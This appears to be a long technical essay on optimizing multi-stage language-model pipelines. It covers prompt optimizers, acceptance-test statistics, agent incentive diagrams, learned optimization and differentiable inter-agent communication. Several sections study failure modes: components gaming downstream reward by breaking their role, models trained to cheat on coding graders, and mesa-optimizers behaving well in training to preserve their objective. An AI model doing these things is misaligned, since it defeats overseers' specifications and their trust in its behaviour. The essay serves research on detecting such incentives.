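Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also tried changing one module at a time. This makes it harder to blame the wrong module, but it was much slower and no more effective in their early experiments. They note that improving one stage may not help until another stage improves too. For example, the best version of the Everest pipeline might pair a Decomposer that writes "#1" with a Solver whose instructions explain how to resolve it. Changing the Decomposer first would lower the score, and changing the Solver first would do little while the Decomposer was still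 writing "Nepal". A search over combinations can find the pair. However, MIPRO can only choose from its original list of instructions, so it never uses the scores to write better ones.

### Criticism passed backwards

TextGrad relies much more on diagnosis. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes it in three stages. First, an evaluator model compares the pipeline's output with a reference and writes a criticism. Then, for each module, another model writes suggestions based on the run and the criticism from later modules. Finally, an optimizer model rewrites each module's prompt to follow the suggestions. Researchers call each of these backward messages a textual gradient.

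A language model would therefore read a criticism of the Solver and write a criticism of the Decomposer, which the Decomposer's editor would then work from. Each additional stage adds another rewrite of the criticism.

None of the three stages tests whether a rewritten prompt works. TextGrad uses the score to choose which version to edit next. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) reports that TextGrad always continues from the best-scoring candidate so far.

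Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) write in *FLOWBOT* that, as far as they know, TextGrad's original experiments all used a single layer, so those experiments did not test messages passing through several modules. Their own system, FlowBot, passes criticism through every step of a pipeline, using prompts that they published. The critic of the last step receives the correct answer and the evaluation result. The critic of each earlier step receives the question, that step's input and output, the next step's output, and the criticism of the next step. It is explicitly prompted to say how the output should change "so that the NEXT step would perform better", which covers downstream benefit only one step ahead.

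Yu and colleagues traced one error all the way back. The question came from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. It asked when the university whose basketball team G. W. Leach led was founded. The answer is 1846, for Bucknell University, but the pipeline returned 1865. Reading from the last step to the first, the messages were as follows:

| Step | What the step did | What its critic asked for |
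|---|---|---|
| 6. Final answer | Returned 1865 | A correct answer from earlier steps, or a check before answering |
| 5. Verification | Replaced 1846 with 1865 | Checks against several authoritative sources |
| 4. Extraction | Extracted 1846 | Confidence scores and alternatives, in case 1846 was wrong |
| 3. Targeted search | Found a passage giving 1846 | A note marking that passage, and confidence scores |
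| 2. Identification | Identified Bucknell | Confidence scores and any other candidates |
| 1. First search | Found a passage linking Leach to Bucknell | Highlighting of that passage, and confidence scores |

Step 5 caused the error by inventing a claim that Leach had coached at Kentucky. Step 5's critic correctly treated 1846 as the right answer and blamed step 5. Step 4's critic received that message but still repeated step 5's claim that 1846 conflicted with authoritative historical data, and recommended flagging the answer as doubtful. Yu and colleagues describe the step 4 critic's message as a correct diagnosis in their main text, but the full version in their appendix shows that it was partly wrong. By step 1, the message mentioned neither year and had become general advice about highlighting and confidence.

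Some of that advice might have helped anyway. Step 4 passed only a year to step 5, so attaching the source passage would have given step 5 some evidence to check. But the new prompt for step 5 tells it to consult "common knowledge", even though the false claim about Kentucky came from the model's own supposed knowledge. Finding out which edits help requires running the pipeline with them.

FlowBot tests its edits in bundles. For each batch of five questions, it rewrites the prompts in ten rounds and rearranges the steps in two, then scores the result on a validation set (questions held back from the editing). It keeps the best version at the end. A harmful edit can therefore survive if it is bundled with helpful ones. Yu and colleagues generally found the messages sensible but could not check them all, so this example doesn't show how often the messages are wrong.

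Trace, which appeared at about the same time as TextGrad, does not pass messages from module to module. According to Lee and colleagues, an evaluator writes one overall comment on the result. Then, in a single call, a language model rewrites all the prompts involved, using this comment and the relevant part of the execution graph, a record of which steps ran and what passed between them. The model editing the Decomposer's prompt would thus receive the Solver's actual attempt to handle "#1" rather than a summary that had passed through other critics.

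Lee and colleagues say that this keeps errors from building up from one message to the next and avoids extra model calls for each added module. But the editor has to read a longer record and work out which module was at fault. The cycle they describe has no acceptance test. Passing criticism one step at a time may still be worth the errors, since FlowBot scored somewhat higher that way than when one call wrote all the criticism.

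### Diagnosis followed by a test

GEPA bases each edit on a diagnosis and uses a test to decide whether to keep it. It maintains a pool of candidate pipelines that starts with only the original. In each round, it picks a candidate and one module to edit, taking the modules in turn, and runs the candidate on three training questions. A reflection model then receives the module's current prompt, a record of the runs, the scores and any written feedback, and proposes a new instruction.

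GEPA runs the edited pipeline on the same three questions and discards the edit unless the average score rises. If it does, GEPA adds the new pipeline to the pool and scores it on a larger validation set, which had 300 questions in the HotpotQA experiment. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the pipeline with the highest average validation score.

Because GEPA updates modules in turn, it may propose a new Decomposer prompt after a failure that the Solver alone caused. It also tests one module's edit at a time, so it could miss an improvement that requires changing the Decomposer and Solver prompts together. An optional step merges modules from different candidates, but each candidate must already have improved on a common ancestor.

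The written feedback can contain more than the outcome. For HotpotQA, Agrawal and colleagues gave each stage feedback listing the relevant documents the pipeline had not yet found. For a module that writes search queries, this is close to a standard for its own output. The score still measured the final answer, so if the reflection model edited a prompt to find more documents, the edit would be kept only if it led to better answers.

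To choose which candidate to build on, GEPA finds those that score highest on at least one validation question, removes any that another candidate matches or beats on every question, and picks at random from the rest, favoring those that lead on more questions. A pipeline with a mediocre average can therefore still serve as a starting point if it handles some questions that others get wrong.

### Why the test can work when the diagnosis is wrong

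Suppose that, after a failure with "#1", the reflection model wrongly concludes that the Solver failed because the language was too formal. It adds "use plain, specific nouns" to the Decomposer's prompt. The Decomposer then writes "Nepal" more often, so the success rate rises and the optimizer will probably keep the edit.

Now suppose the reflection model correctly identifies that the Decomposer has been doing the Solver's job. It adds a rule against naming anything found in the passages, and the share of A falls to 10%. The Decomposer does its assigned job better, but the pipeline succeeds only 44% of the time, so the edit will probably fail.

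This can be written as a general result. Let s be the true success rate of the pipeline after an edit, and let a(s) be the chance that the test accepts it. The average success rate of accepted edits is E[s·a(s)] / E[a(s)]. Subtracting the average for all proposed edits gives

E[s | accepted] − E[s] = Cov(s, a(s)) / E[a(s)]

If better pipelines are more likely to pass, the covariance is never negative. It is positive whenever the proposals differ in ways that change their chance of passing. The reasons behind the proposals don't appear in the formula, so the test selects for downstream success even if the diagnoses are wrong.

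The diagnosis still matters because the test can only select among proposed edits. If none of them makes the Decomposer send A more often, the test can't select for that behavior. A good diagnosis also makes useful proposals more common, which saves runs.

A written diagnosis is therefore poor evidence of why the optimizer kept a prompt. Anyone can read the prompt, but the shortcut might look like harmless advice about nouns. To see what the advice does, a developer would need to compare the Decomposer's outputs and the pipeline's scores with and without it.

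### How much three questions can tell

Three questions make for a very noisy test. Consider an edit that raises the share of A from 50% to 90%, and so raises success from 60% to 76%. Assume that the old and new pipelines each run on their own independent batch of three. The chances of each number of correct answers are:

| Correct answers | Old pipeline | New pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 1.4% |
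| 1 | 28.8% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 41.6% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 43.9% |

The new pipeline passes only if it gets more answers right than the old one. The probability of this is

0.131 × 0.064 + 0.416 × 0.352 + 0.439 × 0.784 ≈ 0.50

where the second number in each product is the chance that the old pipeline got fewer right. The edit would raise success by 16 percentage points, and the test rejects it half the time. It ties in 31% of cases and scores lower in 19%. A useless edit, which leaves success at 60%, passes 34% of the time by luck.

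In GEPA, both pipelines answer the same three questions, so treating their results as independent is a simplification. If some questions are much harder than others, two equally good pipelines will tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. They would then tie more often, so fewer useless edits would pass.

Even a random critic would make some progress with this test. Suppose it proposes the useful edit, the useless edit and the harmful edit (which lowers success to 44%) equally often. Its proposals then leave success at 60% on average. The three edits pass the test about 50%, 34% and 21% of the time, respectively, so success averages 64.5% across the accepted edits.

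If useful edits are rare, however, most accepted edits will be useless. For example, if one proposal in ten is useful and the rest do nothing, only about one in seven accepted edits will be useful. The prompt may also change when neither message has any advantage. With the stronger Solver, every Decomposer edit leaves success at 80%, and the test accepts 29% of them. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that anything downstream shaped the edited prompt.

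A larger validation set helps to separate the useful edits from the lucky ones. The following table gives the chance that an edited pipeline outscores the original, for independent batches of different sizes:

| Questions in each batch | Useful edit (76%) | Useless edit (60%) | Harmful edit (44%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 34% | 21% |
| 20 | 82% | 44% | 12% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 48% | under 0.1% |

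Useless edits pass more often as the batch grows, because exact ties become rarer. With 300 questions, however, a useless edit's measured gain would usually be within about 4 points of zero, while the useful edit's would be close to 16. Ranking candidates on the larger set, as GEPA does, therefore makes more sense than using it for another pass-or-fail test.

Ranking is also unreliable when gains are small. Among 20 useless candidates, the highest score would average about 65%. The 76% pipeline would still stand out, but one with a true gain of 3 points could easily lose to a useless candidate that scored well by chance.

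The small batch mainly saves runs. Testing an edit on it takes six runs, three before the edit and three after, compared with 300 for validation. If one proposal in ten were useful, GEPA would need about 2,260 runs for each useful edit that reached the pool, compared with about 3,000 if every proposal went straight to validation. Roughly 95% of the 2,260 runs would still go to validation. Agrawal and colleagues also report that validation took up most of GEPA's runs in their experiments, and suggest using smaller or changing validation sets.

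### What written criticism lacks

The term "textual gradient" suggests that written criticism has the useful properties of a derivative. It lacks at least three of them.

Written criticism has no step size. With numerical gradients, a developer can multiply the update by a small number η to change every weight slightly, but one rule added to a prompt might move the Decomposer from sending A half the time to sending it 90% of the time. FlowBot's editing prompt asks for something like a small step by telling the editor to preserve whatever the critics did not fault, but this does not limit how much the module's behaviour changes. REVOLVE, an extension of TextGrad described by Lee and colleagues, found that textual feedback could stall or swing back and forth, and addressed this by showing the critic a history of earlier prompts and responses.

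Prompt optimizers also lack a true chain rule. In FlowBot, a language model's opinion replaces each derivative that backpropagation would multiply, so a small error in step 5's message can lead to a large one in step 4's. Lee and colleagues report that TextGrad overlooks how modules' outputs interact when several feed into one, and a later method called GASO tries to correct this. Critic models also tend to find something to change. In backpropagation, a module whose output has no effect on the result gets a derivative of zero, but in FlowBot's example all four steps that had worked correctly received suggestions for improvement.

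Finally, written criticism comes with no guarantee of improvement. For a small enough step along the exact gradient,

J(θ + η∇J) ≈ J(θ) + η‖∇J‖²

so average reward must rise unless the gradient is zero. Lee and colleagues note that nobody has proved a comparable result for textual gradients. GEPA does have a weaker guarantee. The original pipeline stays in its pool, and it returns the candidate with the best validation score, so that score can't end up lower than it started. The guarantee comes entirely from the acceptance test, and it covers only the recorded scores on the validation questions.

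## Arguments about when training on outcomes gives a component a long-horizon aim

Outcome reward can make the Decomposer's messages more likely to help the Solver succeed without giving the Decomposer an aim. Researchers disagree about how often it also gives the Decomposer an aim. Most of the disagreement is about what training builds inside the Decomposer. A causal diagram can't show this, though it can show whether the training set-up rewards the Decomposer for influencing the Solver.

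### When a message has an incentive behind it

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, represent a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. One node is the agent's decision, and at least one other is its utility, the score that training tries to raise. Under an outcome reward, the Everest pipeline is a chain:

message → Solver's answer → reward

The message is the Decomposer's decision and the reward is its utility.

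An agent has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its influence on X matters to its utility. To check this, take an agent that already decides optimally, and replace X with the value it would have had after some other decision d. Leave the decision's other effects alone. The incentive exists if expected utility changes:

E[U, with X as it would be after d] ≠ E[U]

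An optimal Decomposer always sends A ("Nepal"), so the pipeline succeeds 80% of the time. Replacing the Solver's answer with the one it would have given after B ("#1") lowers the success rate to 40%, so the Decomposer has an incentive to influence the answer. The stronger Solver does equally well after either message, so the replacement makes no difference on average and the Decomposer has no such incentive.

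Everitt and colleagues also proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. The chain has that path with either Solver, so a path shows only that an incentive is possible. A missing path rules it out. If a grader scores the message against the local standard and never looks at the Solver's answer, the arrows are:

message → grade

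message → Solver's answer

The grade does not depend on the answer, so the Decomposer has no incentive to influence the answer, although its message still does. In *LM²*, the decomposer's step reward does depend on the answer, because a verdict on the solver's work feeds into it.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. It has an incentive to change users' opinions because opinions affect clicks. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a fixed model of the user's original preferences. This removes the incentive to change opinions but leaves one to raise predicted clicks. Similarly, replacing the real Solver in a pipeline with a frozen stand-in would leave the Decomposer with an incentive to influence the stand-in. This fits the *MONA* experiment in which gaming returned once a frozen model carried out the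 second step.

The criterion covers one decision at a time and assumes an optimal policy, and it can't say which of two incentives is stronger.

### Taking the incentive away

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposed a way to remove a chosen incentive while keeping the rest of the reward. The paper calls part of an agent's surroundings delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate. One of its cases is a system with deliberately separate roles, like a judge who should apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. The Everest rule against naming Nepal separates roles in much the same way.

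Their method credits an action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. The developer calculates this by setting the delicate part to the value it would have had under some default action. In their demonstration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push that person into a river. A standard agent pushes the person in and collects 10. An agent trained as if the person always stays put takes the long path, but it still responds to events. When the researchers made 10% of its actions random, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the short path, averaging a reward of 1.43.

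This method doesn't carry over well to a simple pipeline. The Decomposer's message affects the reward only through the Solver's answer. If the developer holds that answer at its default, the reward no longer varies with the message, and the Decomposer has nothing to learn from. To remove the incentive, the developer therefore has to give the Decomposer another source of reward, such as the local standard.

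Removing a system's incentive to influence something does not necessarily remove the influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their method for removing such incentives on a simulated news recommender, so that it would have no incentive to change users' interests. The interests drifted more slowly, but they still drifted because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

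### An outer loop that exposed a hidden incentive

Training can also produce a learner that doesn't act on an existing incentive. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as if it weren't there, and investigates what could expose one. The learners in the paper affected their own later inputs instead of a downstream component, but the structure is similar because in both cases an action changes a later result.

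In the first of two small tests, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. A prediction of 0.5 raises the expected squared error on the second number from 1 to 1.25, so a learner that goes above 0.5 accepts a larger error now in exchange for an easier task later.

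In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains 0.5 immediately and loses 1 on the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained the agent with REINFORCE and set the algorithm to count only the current step's reward. They wanted the agent to defect, so an agent that mostly cooperated failed the test.

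Learners given ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it overwrites the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts their learning rates. The loss and the rewards stayed the same, but learners in large populations often failed. Shorter intervals made failure more likely by giving the outer loop more chances to select.

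The outer loop's longer time horizon seems to be one cause. With REINFORCE as the outer loop, which summed reward over each interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. Population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals, so something else must also contribute. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago and is already receiving the benefit, so selection on current reward alone can favor it.

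They found support for this in Q-learning, which here kept an average of the reward that followed each action. With no outer loop and no weight on future reward, it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. These runs had a contrived start, with one invented memory of defecting for a reward of −0.5 and an initial state that counted as cooperation. Without such a start, Q-learning always learned to defect.

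To remedy this, the researchers rotated learners through copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited a different learner. This brought failures close to the ordinary level in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and one-step intervals. Rotation also stopped Q-learning from ever settling on mostly cooperating.

In a simulated news recommender, the outer loop made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of people who kept using the service change faster. At equal accuracy, it increased these changes only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Rotation didn't reduce the changes. When Farquhar, Carey and Everitt repeated the experiment, rotation slowed learning at first, which looked like less drift, but eventually led to more. The simulation guaranteed that users would change somewhat, so only the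 extra change from selection is evidence about incentives.

Developers often choose among trained pipelines by final score, which adds an outer loop of selection on outcomes. Suppose a developer trains ten Decomposers purely on the local standard, and they break their role by sending A between 5% and 25% of the time. Their pipelines succeed between 42% and 50% of the time, and the pipelines whose Decomposers send A more often succeed more often. If the developer keeps the pipeline with the best final score, and tests enough to measure it accurately, they keep the Decomposer that breaks its role most often. Choosing checkpoints or learning rates by final score can have the same effect.

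The experiment is also good evidence that shaping doesn't require an aim. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma was a single number that set its probability of defecting, so it could not represent a prediction about the next round. It gave up reward now for more later because the outer loop had favored agents that did so.

### The case for learned aims

Larger networks have room for predictions and plans. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized for from what it optimizes for. A bottle cap is optimized to hold water in, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. In the paper's sense, a network optimizes only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer.

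Their main argument for expecting these networks is that a search made at run time can fit the case at hand, while training has to prepare for every case in advance. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose training can supply P bits, shared among N situations that each need a different policy. Building a network that can do x bits of its own search costs f(x) of them. Each situation then receives

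(P − f(x))/N + x

If N is the number of situations, the best number of bits of run-time search, x, is the point where one more bit takes N bits of training. Suppose, for illustration, that x bits of search take f(x) = x² bits of training. The best x is then N/2, so two situations would justify one bit of search, and twenty would justify ten, provided that P, the total bits of training available, is at least 100.

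Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model and report no experiments. Applied to pipelines, it suggests that the variety of receivers matters. If a Decomposer always works with the same small Solver, a rule like "name the country" can help on all of the many questions it sees. If it worked with hundreds of Solvers that needed different things, a general ability to work out what each one needs would be more useful. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that narrow tasks make learned search less likely, which would be a reason to divide work among specialised components. They also expect penalties on running time to favor ready-made rules.

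Training could still produce the wrong aim. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent might head for the doors or for anything red. A Decomposer might similarly learn to aim for messages that contain a proper noun if no Solver in its training handled such messages badly.

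The time horizon of a component's aim is a separate matter. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a system that behaves well in training so that its objective survives later updates. Such a system needs an objective that extends across updates, whereas a Decomposer that aims at the Solver's success needs to look ahead only to the end of the current run.

Training a component over a shorter horizon may not shorten the horizon of its aim. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a later post that Hubinger co-wrote, distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition. In its example, pressing a button gives a reward of 1 in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about this episode should press it. But the agent might reason that earlier copies of itself think the same way, so if it doesn't press the button, they probably didn't either, and it avoids the −10 in this episode. It would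 then not press the button, even though it doesn't care about the future. The post presents this as a possibility, and the argument requires an agent that reasons about its own copies.

The Decomposer in a pipeline often acts only once per run, and the reward for that action comes from the final result. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes systems that seek the return on a single action, and predicts that in typical cases they will behave like systems that seek the return on the whole episode. For a Decomposer that acts once, the two aims are the same, so ignoring future rewards wouldn't keep it focused on its own job.

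### The reply that reward builds habits

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, but doesn't by itself become the goal. If a robot earns reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens its routines for recognising and picking up trash. Thoughts about reward gain strength only if the robot was already having them and they contributed to the action. Turner compares them to thoughts about a blue wall in the training room, which nobody expects to make blue walls the robot's goal.

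Turner responds to the claim that training selects for reward-seekers by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. In the Everest pipeline, a correct final answer, a Solver that understands its question, and a message that names a country may all accompany reward equally often. Training on that pipeline alone can't favor a Decomposer that pursues one of these over a Decomposer that pursues another.

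Turner argues only against reward as an agent's main goal, and expects trained agents to pursue things such as getting trash put away. This objection is consistent with both a Decomposer that aims at the Solver's success and one that acts only out of habit.

Turner later limited the argument to model-free policy gradients, such as REINFORCE, and the essay notes that it doesn't analyse what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model. That gap matters for pipelines built from language models, because a pretrained model can already write "the Solver is small, so I should name the country" before its first reward. If it does, and the answer is right, a policy gradient makes both the reasoning and the message more likely. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records that the writer Gwern also disputes the general claim and considers reward to be the target of a broad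 range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

Varying the Solver would separate some of these possibilities. Suppose the Decomposer sends A with probability sigmoid(h + cz). The weight h is a plain habit of sending A. The weight c makes the message depend on the Solver, with z = 1 for the original Solver and z = −1 for one with the opposite needs, which succeeds 40% of the time after A and 80% after B. Both weights start at 0. With only the original Solver, both have a gradient of 0.1, so training strengthens the habit and the dependence equally. With each Solver half the time, the results are:

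- for h, 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0
- for c, 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1

Now only the dependence on the Solver grows. That is still not an aim, because a rule with one entry per Solver would work just as well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) makes the same point about training in general. If training uses only a few kinds of reward, a patchwork of narrow motivations can earn as much reward as a single broad one. But the patchwork does worse each time a new situation arises that none of its motivations covers. The paper's case for broad motivations therefore depends on how varied training is, as does the argument about learned search.

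Recent measurements suggest that both results occur. Højmark and colleagues also used their contrasting-beliefs test on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks, this time with beliefs about which coding style graders reward. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap between copies grew from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, the gap changed far less. The researchers note that a model can learn to cheat through a narrow rule, such as always skipping difficult tests, without considering reward. The models weren't parts of pipelines, and the beliefs were about a grader rather than a downstream component.

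### What each route could leave behind

The following comparison is an inference from how the three routes work, since none of these arguments was about pipelines with different routes.

An upstream component trained with backpropagation doesn't need to represent its receiver, because the derivatives already contain the information about what suits the receiver. If the receiver is fixed, the component will most likely learn a habit that fits it closely. A large network could still learn to predict what its receiver will do, especially if receivers vary and the network has some input that identifies them.

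Policy gradients can produce the same kind of habit. If the component is a language model that reasons before it writes, they can also strengthen its explicit reasoning about the receiver. The answer-planting by Cao and colleagues' Decomposer could come from either the habit or the reasoning.

A prompt edit can state the purpose of a module's output outright. An optimizer might add, "Name the country, because the Solver can't resolve references like #1". A capable model could plan from that sentence at once, even on questions unlike any in the tuning data. It wouldn't have to learn the aim gradually, because it can already work toward a stated purpose. Some optimized prompts do state the purpose of the module's output.

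Hubinger and colleagues suspect that an objective a model learns about through its input is less stable than one that training builds into the model. The model may use the information while pursuing something else. But a developer can read and delete a sentence in the input that states an objective, which is much harder to do with an objective stored in the weights.

Stating a component's purpose may also widen it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) lists a particularly ambitious task as one way an AI might acquire an ambitious goal. A Decomposer told to "make sure the final answer is right" has a wider job than one told to write clear sub-questions, and it may answer the question itself.

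Prompt optimization can also produce a habit with no stated purpose. An optimized prompt might include "Use plain, specific nouns" with no reason attached, and the worked examples that DSPy collects show only what earlier successful messages looked like. Whether a component gains a long-horizon aim may therefore depend more on the prompt's wording than on whether the developer tuned it.

### Telling a habit from an aim

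One test is to leave the Decomposer unchanged and replace the Solver with one that handles "#1" well but fails on names. A Solver that was simply better would give the Decomposer no reason to change. If the Decomposer keeps writing "Nepal", that is consistent with a habit, but a Decomposer with an aim would do the same if it had no information about the replacement.

The test therefore needs to control what the Decomposer is told about the Solver as well as which Solver it has. A developer could run the old and new Solvers, each with a description of the old one and then with a description of the new one. If the messages follow the description even when it is false, the Decomposer is acting on beliefs about the Solver. A component can't pass this test, whatever it has learned, if it has no input that could carry such a description, as in many pipelines with continuous messages.

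Models may distrust a description in the prompt or read it as an instruction, so Højmark and colleagues used invented documents instead. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) suggests an easier method, which is to write the belief into the start of the model's own reasoning and let the model continue from there. This wouldn't work well if the model does the relevant reasoning without writing it down.

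Beliefs about the grader can then separate aims that usually go together. In the table below, every Decomposer is under the standing rule against naming Nepal, and each column gives what it has learned to believe:

| What drives the Decomposer | Solver needs names; grader rewards correct answers | Solver needs "#1"; grader rewards correct answers | Solver needs "#1"; grader rewards messages with names |
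|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of naming | "Nepal" | "Nepal" | "Nepal" |
| Its assigned job | "#1" | "#1" | "#1" |
| The Solver's success | "Nepal" | "#1" | "#1" |
| Reward | "Nepal" | "#1" | "Nepal" |

Real components would probably produce a mix of messages, so the useful measure is how often each message appears. The developer also needs the same measurement from before tuning. Suppose a tuned Decomposer writes "Nepal" in 85% of runs when it believes that the Solver needs names, and in 20% when it believes the opposite. If the untuned model already had a gap of 60 points, training contributed little of the tuned model's 65-point gap, and most of the ability to work for the Solver was there from the start. The 65-point gap would then be weak evidence that training produced an aim.

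## Experiments that pass gradients from one model to another

Backpropagation from one model to another needs a continuous interface between them, at least during training. Researchers first used backpropagation this way between small networks that had to invent a code, and later between language models that exchange internal numbers instead of text.

### Learning to send one bit

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways for a team of networks, called agents, to learn a code for communicating. Each agent sees only part of the situation, and all of them share one reward. They can send each other bits, which have no meaning at the start.

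Both methods use Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward of each available action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Training reduces the squared error in these estimates.

In Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), no gradient passes between agents, and sending a message is an action like any other. The sender estimates how much reward will follow a 0 or a 1, usually sends whichever it expects to earn more, and corrects its estimate using the team's reward.

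In Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning (DIAL), the sender produces a real number during training. DIAL adds random noise to it, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and feeds that to the receiver as the message. The gradient of the receiver's squared error passes back through the message into the sender's weights. After training, the message is 1 if the sender's number is positive and 0 otherwise.

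That gradient pushes the sender towards messages that make the receiver's reward estimates more accurate, which isn't quite the same as pushing it towards higher reward. A receiver with accurate estimates will usually act well, so the two goals mostly agree, but a message that only helped the receiver foresee a failure would also reduce the error in its estimates.

One of the tasks was a riddle about prisoners. Each day, a warden takes a randomly chosen prisoner to a room with a light switch. The prisoner can set the switch and can announce that everyone has visited the room. The prisoners, as a team, get a reward of 1 if the announcement is true, −1 if it is false, and 0 if nobody makes one before time runs out.

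With three prisoners, both methods learned the best possible strategy within 5,000 episodes, and DIAL was substantially faster than RIAL when the agents shared one set of weights. DIAL learned to use the light to record whether one or two prisoners had already visited. With four prisoners, DIAL with shared weights did best, and RIAL with separate weights did no better than agents that couldn't communicate.

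The gap was wider in two games with images of handwritten digits. In one, two agents each saw a digit and exchanged one bit per step. After receiving four bits, each had to guess the other's digit. DIAL reached the best possible performance, while RIAL failed to learn. In the other, each agent saw a red or green digit and could send a single bit. Reporting whether the digit was odd earned a higher reward than reporting its color. DIAL again did substantially better, while RIAL kept fluctuating around poor codes.

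Foerster and colleagues explain this with a smaller problem. The sender sees one random bit and the receiver sees another. The reward is 1 or −1, depending on both bits and the receiver's action. Until the receiver acts on the message, the average reward is 0 for every message, so RIAL's sender has nothing to learn from.

To see why DIAL's sender can still learn, let u be 1 or −1 according to the receiver's own bit and action, so that the reward is u when s = 0 and −u when s = 1. Suppose that the receiver's estimate already depends slightly on the message m, and equals c·m·u for some small positive c. Because u² = 1, the squared error is

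(cm − 1)² when s = 0

(cm + 1)² when s = 1

At m = 0 the slopes are −2c and 2c for any u. Training therefore raises m when s is 0 and lowers it when s is 1, so the sender starts to send different messages for different bits. The argument assumes that the receiver's estimates already respond to the message while its actions do not.

These games are good evidence of shaping, because the bits meant nothing beforehand and only the team's reward could give them a use. For the same reason, the games can't show what happens when the outcome conflicts with a component's assigned job. They also don't compare backpropagation with policy gradients, because both methods tested are forms of Q-learning. A policy gradient with a good baseline might have done better or worse than RIAL.

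### Turning a number into a bit

DIAL's agents send numbers during training and bits afterward, so the method is exposed to relaxation bias. Adding noise to the numbers during training was essential for controlling this bias. In the prisoner game, senders trained without noise produced numbers clustered around the middle, where rounding to a bit loses most of the differences between them. Adding noise split the numbers into two well-separated groups. Foerster and colleagues calculated that when the noise has a standard deviation above 2, a receiver can reliably tell only two values apart. The training channel then carries about as much information as the one-bit channel used afterward.

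*An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues, 2022) compared DIAL's discretization method with four others, using a slightly modified DIAL and five runs of each. In the matching games, each agent receives a number, broadcasts a message, and then indicates whether all the agents received the same number. The score is the number of agents that are right. The small game has three agents and four possible numbers, and the large one has five agents and 256 possible numbers. In the noisy game, ten agents each receive a 0 or a 1, and there is a 50% chance that a bit of the message flips on the way. In the navigation game, a speaker tells a listener which of three landmarks to go to, and the score falls with the listener's distance from it.

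| Method | Small matching (max. 3) | Large matching (max. 5) | Noisy matching (max. 10) | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL's noisy number | 2.92 | 4.60 | 9.90 | −22.3 |
| Straight-through | 3.00 | 4.97 | 5.14 | −32.2 |
| Straight-through with DIAL's noise | 2.94 | 4.67 | 9.91 | −30.0 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 2.69 | 4.59 | 9.89 | −21.5 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 2.91 | 4.76 | 9.84 | −24.2 |

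Plain straight-through was the best method in the first two games. In the large game, it came close to the maximum after 5,000 training iterations, while the other methods took more than 60,000 to reach their best results. The other methods all add noise, so a sender has to output numbers well away from zero before the receiver can read the message.

But in the noisy game, plain straight-through scored 5.14, barely above the 5 that agents would average by always answering "same" without communicating. Its senders ended up sending the same message for both numbers. Vanneste and colleagues suspect that noise during training prepares the other methods for errors in the channel. The noise also seemed to help in the navigation game by making the speaker try more messages.

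They recommend DIAL's own method, straight-through with DIAL's noise, and straight-through Gumbel-softmax for general use. Recommending straight-through with DIAL's noise looks doubtful, since it did nearly as badly as plain straight-through at navigation. Its scores there had a standard deviation of 9.4, though, so its true rank is uncertain. A method's bias and variance on a single update aren't enough to decide which one to use, because the noise also affects which codes the agents discover.

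### Language models that share a cache

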